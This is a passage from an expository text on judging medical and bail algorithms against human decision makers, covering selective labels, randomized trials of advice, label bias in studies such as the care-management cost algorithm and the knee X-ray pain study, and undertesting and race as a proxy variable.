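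The analyst has test results for only one side of the disagreement. The test found 6 blockages among the 80 patients whom only the doctors chose, so the algorithm would have missed those 6 and still found the other 34. The 80 patients whom only the algorithm chose were never tested. If at least 7 of them had a blockage, the algorithm would have found more blockages than the doctors, and if 5 or fewer had one, it would have found fewer.

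Filling in the missing results from tested patients with similar records can overstate how many blockages the algorithm would find. The doctors saw the patients, and may have sent these 80 home because they looked well, without recording that. If a fifth of the similar tested patients had blockages, the analyst would credit the algorithm with 16 more, for a total of 50 against the doctors' 40. If only 4 of the 80 had blockages, the true total is 38.

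Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for a hearing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that release may also depend on whether the defendant can pay the bail that the judge sets. Some outcomes are therefore missing because defendants could not pay. The same could happen in medicine when a doctor orders a test and the patient cannot afford it.

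The missing outcomes also tend to hide one kind of error more than the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer wrongly approved someone, the default appeared in the company's data. When an officer wrongly refused someone, the mistake harmed the applicant but didn't appear in the data. An emergency department likewise has a record of every needless test, but may never hear again from a patient it wrongly sent home. If its doctors wrongly send home more patients from group X than from other groups, its records will also miss more of the mistakes made with group X.

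Statisticians have a standard correction for unrepresentative samples: they give extra weight to the tested patients who most resemble the untested ones. This does not correct for information that doctors used but did not record. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that it often fails even when the record is complete. For instance, if doctors never test young patients with a normal heart tracing, there are no tested patients of that kind to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from cases in which experts consistently agree, using the agreed decision in place of the missing outcome. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but if they all underestimate the risk in group X, the substitute outcomes will contain the same mistake.

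### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Random assignment offers a way around the problem. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges by rota, so that each judge sees much the same mix of defendants. A lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose later behaviour is on record. Suppose 18 of them failed to return to court.
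2. Let the algorithm pick the 10 it considers riskiest and count them as jailed. That leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released.
3. Count the failures among the remaining 80. If there are 11, and the strict judge's 80 produced 14, the algorithm chose the extra 10 better than the strict judge did.

Every outcome the method uses really happened, so none has to be guessed. The method also holds the release rate fixed, so the algorithm cannot do better simply by jailing more people. But the lenient judge has already removed 10 defendants, perhaps using information the algorithm doesn't have. The result therefore applies to an algorithm used after a lenient judge, and may not apply to one used alone.

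In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this approach on bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model on defendants whom judges had released, then compared its choices with those of stricter judges. In their policy simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

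Those percentages depend on more assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because the simulation lets the model release people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how these people would have behaved, and tested how wrong the estimates could be before the gains disappeared. They also worried that judges might be pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial inequity, in which case a judge who predicts missed hearings less well than the model may still do better on those goals.

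Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, also used the nearly random assignment of New York bail judges, but to build less discriminatory algorithms. They call an algorithm discriminatory if its inputs differ systematically between people from different groups who would behave the same way. They measured those differences and removed them from the inputs. The resulting algorithms also predicted more accurately, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes.

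### Testing for heart attack

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer applied similar reasoning to emergency medicine in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model to predict whether testing a patient for a heart attack would reveal a blockage. The comparison was simple among tested patients. Doctors had tested many people the model rated as very low risk, and those tests rarely led to any benefit.

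The untested patients had no test results, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to them afterwards. Those the model rated as high risk went on to have heart attacks or die often enough to suggest that doctors should have tested many of them. This evidence is not fully conclusive, because a doctor may have had a good reason not to test, such as a patient being too frail for surgery.

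Doctors on some emergency shifts test more patients than doctors on others, and patients do not choose who is on duty. The study used this variation to see whether more testing helped. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better afterwards, while low-risk patients had more tests without doing better. Doctors were therefore testing too few high-risk patients and too many low-risk ones, which a simple rule to test less would not fix.

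The study examined mistakes in general, so it would need a separate analysis for each racial group to serve as a baseline for bias. Later diagnoses are also an imperfect substitute for a test, because a disease can go undiagnosed when patients are tested too little.

### Assigning the advice at random

When an algorithm only advises, researchers can randomize whether the decision-maker sees its advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. A judge saw the score and its recommendation in randomly chosen hearings and decided the others without them.

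The researchers can calculate the difference in error rates exactly, even though the missing outcomes prevent them from calculating either error rate. Randomization gives both sets of hearings, on average, the same number of people who would behave well if released without cash bail. Nobody knows that number, but whatever it is, if the judge releases 700 such people with the advice and 680 without it, the advice must have spared 20 people a needless demand for bail. This method works only if the advice affects outcomes solely through the judge's decision, so defendants must not learn whether the judge saw a score.

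The recommendations made little difference. The judge's decisions differed from them in 30% of cases when the judge did not see them and in about 25% when the judge did, and the judge's overall error rate did not change significantly. Following the recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to current models.

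This study and the New York one made different comparisons, so their results are less opposed than they look. In the Dane County hearings where the judge received no algorithmic advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail about 37% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. If needless bail counts as an error as serious as a missed hearing, a harsher rule will do badly even if it ranks defendants well. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues compared their model with judges at the same release rate, so strictness could not affect their result. Comparisons of algorithms with clinicians also need to account for strictness, because a vendor or hospital can usually change the cut-off.

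### Bounds

The Dane County trial had no hearings in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could not calculate exactly how it would have done. They instead worked out the best and worst results consistent with the data. In 89 of the 943 hearings without advice, or 9.4%, the judge imposed cash bail on someone whom the algorithm would have released without it. If all 89 would have behaved well, the judge was wrong every time and the algorithm right. If none would have, the reverse is true. D'Amour gives the resulting range for a comparison with one group of human decisions:

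width of the range = (1 + c) × share of cases that the human refuses and the algorithm would accept

Here c is how much a wrong refusal counts relative to a wrong acceptance. If the two count equally, c is 1 and the range is 18.8 percentage points wide, which is too wide for many purposes. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed it by combining both sets of hearings, since each included outcomes of some releases that the other did not.

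In the chest-pain example, the same approach estimates that the algorithm would find between 34 and 114 blockages, compared with the doctors' 40. Because 40 falls within that range, we cannot tell from the data which finds more. The range is likely to be even wider for a group whose patients doctors seldom test.

Sometimes an algorithm can be judged even when outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a way to check whether an algorithm in use can be improved on whatever the missing outcomes are. When it can, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap between their selection rates. This is a mathematical result, and they have not yet published an application to real patients. But it would let a regulator reject some algorithms even if the missing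 outcomes are never collected.

### Is beating present practice enough?

Suppose the hospital has solved these problems and knows that A would find 75 patients in group X and 90 in group Y. Some people would say the hospital should start using A because patients would get better care than they do now. Others would say a hospital must not adopt a tool it knows to be biased, even if its clinicians do worse.

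The case for adopting an algorithm begins with how poor present decisions can be. Mullainathan, writing about criminal justice, calls the system "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". In the example, if each round of patients represents a year, 25 people whom A would have found go unfound in a year without it, 15 of them in group X. Anyone who rejects A on behalf of group X has to justify that decision to those 15 people.

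The best reply is that a third option may exist. Suppose that another year's work would produce algorithm C, which finds 88 patients in group X and 90 in group Y. If the hospital waited for C, it would miss 25 patients whom A would have found that year, but C would then find 13 more each year than A and make up the difference in about two years. This is a good reason to wait only if using A now would prevent the hospital from switching to C next year.

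Much of the dispute about delay therefore depends on entrenchment, meaning that a tool in use becomes harder to replace. The hospital may have spent its budget on A, and the vendor may see no need to improve a product that is already selling. A's decisions may also affect the records used to train C. Paulus and Kent describe how this could happen in intensive care, where a model trained partly on hospitals that give up on patients early would predict more deaths among the kind of patients those hospitals see, and the predictions would support giving up even earlier. But clinicians' habits can also last for decades, and a hospital has no contract renewal at which to reconsider them. Entrenchment is a reason to insist on an end date and an exit clause, and to refuse A only where those would not work.

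The main objection to the absolute standard is levelling down. A hospital that rejects B because it widens the gap loses 2 patients in group X and 15 in group Y without helping anyone. Strict equality can also hurt a disadvantaged group, as it would in diabetes screening. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a lung cancer model with a recommended screening threshold of 2% risk. Screening at that threshold missed 10% of Black people with cancer, 13% of White people, 28% of Asian people and 44% of Hispanic people. Using a different threshold for each group to bring every miss rate to about 15% would miss more Black people with cancer than before. It would also send some Hispanic and Asian people for scans at a risk as low as 1.1% or 1.3%, where the expected drawbacks exceed the benefits. Coots and colleagues conclude that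 developers should judge an algorithm by its effects on people's lives and stop trying to equalize error rates.

Their argument, like the one about diabetes screening, is much weaker when treatment is scarce. Suppose the hospital in the example can treat only 130 people and chooses at random among those it has found. About 56 of the 130 places go to group X with clinicians alone, but only about 51 with B, because B finds so many more patients in group Y. A widening gap can therefore harm group X even though B finds more of its patients.

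A limited budget can also force a choice between an equal split and the largest total benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme that pays for rides to court on a fixed budget, in a city where Black residents live further from the courthouse. Maximising appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produced 710. Many people would accept 20 fewer appearances for an equal split, and the consequentialist view allows this as long as those who choose it acknowledge the loss.

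Opponents of a biased tool also appeal to responsibility. A clinician who misses patients in group X may not know it, but a hospital that installs A has seen the figures and signed the contract, which seems to make it more answerable for A's misses. However, once the hospital also has the figures for its clinicians, keeping them in charge is just as deliberate. The hospital has a duty to act on what it knows in either case, and that knowledge is not by itself a reason to choose the option that misses more people.

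Grote and Keeling would assign the responsibility differently. Since they judge fairness by the final decision, they allow an algorithm that works better for one group, provided clinicians correct the imbalance. They have in mind tools that favour disadvantaged patients, but the argument would apply equally to A. As they admit, this would be hard for clinicians, who would have to notice an error in a system they may not understand, with little time to do so. A hospital that relies on this defence should have to show that its clinicians do correct the bias.

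Forbidding an algorithm that misses 25 patients in one group and 10 in the other seems like a double standard if the hospital employs clinicians who miss 40 and 20. There are some reasons to be stricter with the algorithm. Clinicians' biases vary, so a patient whom one doctor misses may do better with the next, whereas a second hospital using the same algorithm would probably repeat the mistake. Developers can also test the algorithm on thousands of cases before anyone is hurt, and can often change it more easily than a profession can change its habits. It is therefore fair to expect more of the algorithm and to demand testing, monitoring and repair, but these reasons don't show that patients are better off with clinicians who miss more of them.

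American employment law has a rule that falls between the two positions. As Liu and colleagues explain, an employer whose selection procedure disadvantages a protected group must show that the procedure is necessary for the business. Even then, the procedure is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. If a similar rule applied to hospitals, the vendor of B could not defend it merely by comparing it with the clinicians, since A is also on the market. The hospital would still have to decide whether A serves its purpose as well as B does, because A finds 13 more patients than B in group X but 5 fewer in group Y, and those 5 people would go untreated.

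## Label bias: when the recorded outcome is wrong

In the chest-pain example, the hospital never learned what was wrong with the patients its doctors sent home. In other cases, every patient has a recorded outcome, but it is wrong more often for one group than for another. A model learns to predict the recorded outcome, called its label. If the label understates illness among Black patients, the model will too, and comparing the model with clinicians against that same label won't reveal the error.

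Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the recorded one. Label bias exists when people with the same true outcome have different recorded outcomes, on average, depending on their group:

average Y′ in group A, given Y ≠ average Y′ in group B, given the same Y

A recorded diagnosis is a biased label for diabetes if, for example, 100 people in each group have diabetes but the records show it for 90 in group A and only 70 in group B. Errors unrelated to group do less harm. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that with random errors, a model needs more data to learn as much. Random errors can also make the model look less accurate than it is, because an evaluation counts a correct prediction as a mistake whenever the record is wrong.

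*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines label bias a little differently, as a difference between groups in how often Y′ equals Y. This definition would miss a record that overlooks 10 ill people in one group and wrongly lists 10 healthy people as ill in another group of the same size. The paper also points out that, under either definition, nobody can find label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the label is supposed to represent. For example, medical bills are an accurate record of spending but may be a biased record of illness.

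A label can be wrong because it measures the wrong thing, as when medical bills are used to represent illness. It can also measure the right thing less accurately in one group. For example, a model may learn from pulse oximeter readings, which miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. A doctor's rating of a patient's pain can have the same problem. A label can also be wrong because nobody tested the patient and the record treats the missing result as a healthy one.

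### Medical costs as a label for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to help choose who gets them. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. Researchers had rarely had access to both the workings of such a tool and the outcomes of the people it scored.

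The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

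The score could be fair as a prediction of cost but unfair as a measure of illness because Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Whatever the cause, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

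The researchers simulated a correction by replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That is the study's best-known result, but a hospital should not expect so large a change from a better model. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients actually had that year, which nobody can know in advance, and they only replaced White patients with Black patients. A more realistic test was to train new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

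| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label for that aim, but argue that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and don't reduce costs overall.

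The number of chronic conditions isn't a perfect label either. It includes only diagnosed conditions, and patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the study found. Moreover, the programme is meant to help people, and the sickest patients aren't always the ones it can help most.

### How far doctors corrected the score

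The software did not make the final decision for most patients. Doctors received information about each patient who scored above the 55th percentile and could have picked out those who were sicker than their scores suggested. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing patients. Choosing at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrollment rate for that band, would have given 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. Ignoring the original score and enrolling those with the most predicted conditions would have given 29.2%.

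Doctors therefore made about a tenth of the correction that was possible within the score bands, and the difference between their choices and a random draw could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). They also didn't choose sicker patients in general. The people enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, while a random draw within the bands would have captured 3.4% and choosing by predicted illness 6.4%.

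This is weak support for the idea that giving clinicians the final say will correct a biased algorithm. But it isn't a fair test of doctors' judgment in general, because enrolment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. The doctors had also seen which patients the score selected, so the study doesn't show whom they would have chosen without it.

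### What followed

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer with their findings. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model as it was, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. At the time of publication, they hoped to use the new label in a later version of the product.

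The article did not name the tool, but New York State's financial and health regulators soon identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. In a letter of 25 October, they told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or else stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Government Technology. The model did predict cost well, but it was biased because cost was what it predicted.

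The practice went well beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost, so a manufacturer that switched to predicting illness would have scored worse. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the society and eight large insurers declined to comment on the study.

Researchers have since looked for ways to catch a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a statistical measure that differed sharply between Black and White high-risk patients when the label was cost, but not significantly when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed with both labels. Such a measure can help people choose between two labels only if they have already thought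 of both.

### Patients' pain as a label for knee damage

Two years after researchers used health data to show that the care-management algorithm was biased, a study of knee X-rays used another algorithm to find a probable bias in a medical standard.

Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint breaks down, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from work on white British patients in the 1950s. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, or from damage in the knee that the grade doesn't reflect. The right treatment depends on the cause, since surgery can repair a knee but won't relieve stress.

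The researchers used data on 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict a patient's own pain score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from an X-ray. As a side task, they trained it to predict the radiologists' grades, to steer it towards medically meaningful features. They then tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data.

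They measured the racial gap with a simple regression:

pain score = constant + b × severity + c × (Black)

Here c is the gap in pain between Black patients and others that remains after the equation accounts for severity. The gap was 10.6 points with no measure of severity. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced it by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. Among patients who also had MRI scans, the radiologists' readings of those scans did no better than the X-ray grade, accounting for 2% of the racial gap, compared with 52% for the network's prediction.

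If doctors decide whether to offer surgery partly based on the grade, they may be turning away people whose knees are the source of their pain. The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with severe pain and severe damage. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, while the total number of knees classed as severely damaged stayed the same.

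Reported pain may also be a biased label if Black and white patients use different numbers to describe the same sensation. No instrument could settle whether they do. But only the patient feels the pain, and relieving it is the main purpose of the surgery, so a patient's report seems a better target than a radiologist's impression of the bone. The network also had only the X-ray as input, so it could not account for pain caused by stress unless something in the image correlated with the stress.

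The network might have picked up signs of a patient's race in the image and learned that patients of that race report more pain. It would then have attributed the racial gap in pain to the knee without finding any damage there. The researchers showed that the network's predictions were still informative after they controlled for race, and that they predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. The network therefore found more than signs of race, but those signs could still account for part of the 43%.

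Better evidence comes from a further experiment in which the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data. The network still accounted for about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. A network trained without Black patients' X-rays could hardly have learned to link signs of being Black with pain, so a fifth is a reasonable, cautious estimate of what the grade misses. Networks trained on equally large but racially mixed data accounted for about twice as much of the gap, either because they learned about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients or because they learned to recognise race.

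Nobody knows which features of the knee the network used. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients (the grade explained 10%), so it would be a poor guide to how much pain any one person is in. When the researchers trained it on data from four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. That is encouraging, but all five sites belonged to the same project, and the researchers called for tests in independent populations. They also didn't test the score in practice, so a trial would be needed to show whether the extra patients who had surgery because of it ended up in less pain.

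### Learning from clinicians and learning from patients

As a check on their methods, the knee researchers also trained their network to copy the radiologists' grade, and it explained 87% of the grade's variation, which a developer would normally consider a success. But even a perfect copy would have accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, the same as the grade itself, and a developer could not have told from its test results that anything was missing.

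A model trained on clinicians' judgments inherits their bias, and comparing its predictions with those judgments cannot reveal that bias. Suppose Black and white patients with the same injury all have pain of 7 out of 10, but doctors record 7 for the white patients and 6 for the Black patients. A model trained on the doctors' ratings predicts 7 and 6, so an audit against those ratings finds no errors. A model trained on the patients' own reports predicts 7 for everyone. In the same audit, it would appear to overestimate Black patients' pain by a point, and auditors might reject it as biased.

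Li and colleagues produced this kind of reversal in a simulation. They took American census data from 1994, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned more than $50,000, and supposed that income was a proxy for something equally common in both sexes, such as a person's contribution to the economy. As they gathered more training data with a method designed to improve fairness, the model's accuracy gap between men and women seemed to shrink when measured against recorded income. Measured against the simulated truth, the gap grew, and the model was less accurate for women, although it had appeared less accurate for men in the recorded data.

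Using a different label doesn't guarantee a fairer model. The care-management score's label reflected unequal care, even though the score wasn't trained to copy doctors. The knee study worked because the researchers had a second label that did not depend on the judgment they doubted. To check a human baseline with an algorithm, researchers need similarly independent evidence, such as patients' reports, later illness or a direct measurement.

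### When leaving something out improves the prediction

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that giving a model more information can do harm when the label is biased. Developers often include all the information they have, expecting useful facts to help and useless ones to do no harm.

Let X be the information a model already uses and Z a further item that the developer might add. Both versions of the model learn to predict the recorded outcome Y′, but what matters is how close they come to the true outcome Y. The theorem concerns people who are alike on X. If, among such people, the predictions that use Z are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with Y, the model without Z has an average squared error at least as small. When the prediction is linear in Z, the condition becomes a matter of signs:

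leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z and Y′ rise together but Z and Y move in opposite directions (or the reverse)

The reason fits on one line. Among people with the same X, adding Z changes the average squared error by:

variance of the predictions that use Z − 2 × (their covariance with Y)

The model without Z gives all these people the same prediction. Adding Z spreads the predictions out, which increases the error unless the spread follows the truth closely enough to compensate. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding Z increases the error. The line also shows that the sign condition is stricter than necessary, since leaving Z out reduces the error whenever the covariance is less than half the variance.

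Suppose patients who live near a large hospital have bills of $3,000 per illness, and patients who live far away have bills of $2,000 per illness because they see fewer specialists. People in both places average two illnesses a year, and a patient's expected number for next year is halfway between last year's number and two. Suppose also that one patient from each place had $6,000 in bills last year. The near patient had two illnesses, and the far patient had three. Next year, we should expect the near patient to have two illnesses and a $6,000 bill, and the far patient to have 2.5 illnesses and a $5,000 bill.

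So among people with the same past bill, those who live near the hospital tend to have higher future bills but less future illness. A model trained on bills and given patients' addresses predicts $6,000 for the patient near the hospital and $5,000 for the one farther away, so it ranks the healthier patient first. Without the addresses, it predicts $5,500 for both. The table converts these predictions to illnesses at $2,500 each.

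| Patient | Expected illnesses | Prediction with address | Prediction without address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the hospital | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Far from the hospital | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Average squared error | | 0.205 | 0.065 |

The predictions with the address have a variance of 0.04 and a covariance with illness of −0.05, so the formula gives 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, which is the difference between the two errors.

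Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests as their main example. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where there are more police. That person probably committed fewer offences, and is therefore less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. If neighbourhood is set to have no effect on behaviour in their simplest model, and their other settings are kept, their formulas give an average squared error in predicting behaviour of about 0.98 from past arrests alone and 1.14 with neighbourhood added. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model less accurate than predicting the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1.00.

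They also used a synthetic version of the care-management data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used everything available, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only current health. At every programme size, the health-only model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also enrolled more Black patients. Because it left out 22 items, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the other model perform worse.

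When the recorded outcome differs from the truth only by random error, the same researchers prove that more information helps, or at least does no harm, so the theorem is not general advice to use less data. It is hard to know which situation applies. A developer can calculate how Z relates to the recorded outcome, but usually not how it relates to the true outcome, because a developer who had the true outcomes would train on them. Someone has to judge the relationship to the true outcome from knowledge of how patients come to be billed or suspects come to be arrested.

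### Patients nobody tested

The selective labels problem leaves gaps in the data, which developers often fill by recording every untested patient as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) cites examples in models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and for infections caught in hospital. Developers have a sensible reason for doing this, since a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small share of patients whom doctors test. But it means that patients whose illness doctors miss are recorded as healthy.

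Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" to mean a difference in testing rates between groups. Undertesting means that one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Comparing overall testing rates therefore cannot establish or rule out undertesting.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups come to a hospital, and 100 in each group have an infection. Doctors test 80 of the infected people in group A and 60 of those in group B. The records then show infection rates of 8% and 6%. A model that can tell the groups apart, even indirectly, will learn that group B is at lower risk. If doctors follow its scores, they will test group B even less, and the group's recorded infection rate will fall further.

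The false records also distort any comparison with clinicians. According to the records, a model that correctly identified all 200 infected people would have raised 20 false alarms in group A and 40 in group B. It would therefore look inaccurate and seem to exaggerate the risk in group B. The doctors would appear to have missed no infections, although they actually missed 60.

Undertesting doesn't always make a model work worse for one group than another. Chang and colleagues used proofs and simulations to study how well a model ranks patients by risk. If two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and those characteristics carry the same risk in both, the model cannot tell the groups apart and ranks patients equally well in each. If one group is at higher risk, undertesting that group creates a performance gap, while undertesting the lower-risk group has little effect because there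 are fewer cases to miss. Gaps can also arise when a disease causes different signs in different groups, as heart attacks may in women and men. Doctors who look for the signs typical of one group will miss cases in the other, and the model will learn to overlook the signs they missed.

These results are about ranking, so they are less reassuring for tools with a fixed cut-off. A model can rank patients correctly and still score them all too low, in which case some who need treatment will fall below the cut-off.

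Chang and colleagues also examined MIMIC-IV, a set of Boston hospital records that many researchers use to train medical AI. It covers 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to get several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so it doesn't show whether Black patients got fewer tests than they needed. The difference is still a reason to be cautious about models that treat the absence of one of these tests as evidence of health.

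Statisticians can sometimes correct for missed cases. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, use the example of diabetes. People without health insurance are less likely to be diagnosed, so an ordinary model trained on diagnoses underestimates their risk. Mikhaeil and colleagues treat the disease as an unseen quantity that leads to a diagnosis only when it passes a threshold, and they set the threshold higher for uninsured people. This made predictions more accurate and more equitable than training on the diagnoses directly. In cases where the theorem implies that a developer should drop a variable, they found that modelling the error in the label worked better than dropping the variable.

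The method requires a good estimate of how many cases go undiagnosed in each group. Public health research provides one for diabetes, but for most conditions a hospital would have to produce its own. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. For an infection, that could mean testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not have tested.

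## Race as a proxy variable and what its removal does

A model with an accurate label can still go wrong because of its inputs. Race is an unusual input because the race recorded on a patient's form does not itself affect the lungs or kidneys. As in the birth calculator, it is a proxy variable for something the model lacks, and whether to keep it depends on what that is.

Race is sometimes a proxy for ancestry. Some people with African ancestry carry variants of the APOL1 gene that make kidney disease more likely. A model that uses race without genetic data may assign some of this added risk to everyone recorded as Black, including the many who don't carry the variants. A genetic test for the variants would be more accurate.

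Race can also stand in for exposures such as polluted air or dusty work. A model that predicts who will fall ill should account for the risk from these exposures, but an equation that defines healthy values should not, because it would then treat the damage they cause as normal.

Access to care is harder to recognize as something race stands in for. An American Heart Association score for patients hospitalized with heart failure assigns Black patients a lower predicted risk of death, because fewer of them died in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in intensive care may have had unusually good access to care. Cardiology services tended to admit people who had already seen one of the hospital's cardiologists, and fewer Black patients had seen one. In a hospital that mainly serves poor patients, the score might underestimate Black patients' risk.

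Finally, race can stand in for the quality of a patient's records, in which case including it may correct an error.

### Family history and colorectal cancer

Doctors ask about relatives with cancer because a family history raises a patient's own risk. But "no family history" may mean that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two large American health systems and found that the completeness of family histories differed by race, ethnicity and language.

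Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested how this affects a prediction of colorectal cancer, using data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop it within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

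One of their models left out race. The other had this form:

log-odds of cancer = other terms + a × (family history) + b × (Black) + c × (family history and Black)

The last term allows the association between reported family history and cancer to differ by race. In the model without race, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the model with race, it multiplied White participants' odds by 1.80 and Black participants' odds by 1.02, so it had almost no predictive value for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

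The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Including race largely corrected these errors. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%, so more Black patients would qualify for screening. However, including race barely improved the model's ability to rank Black participants by risk.

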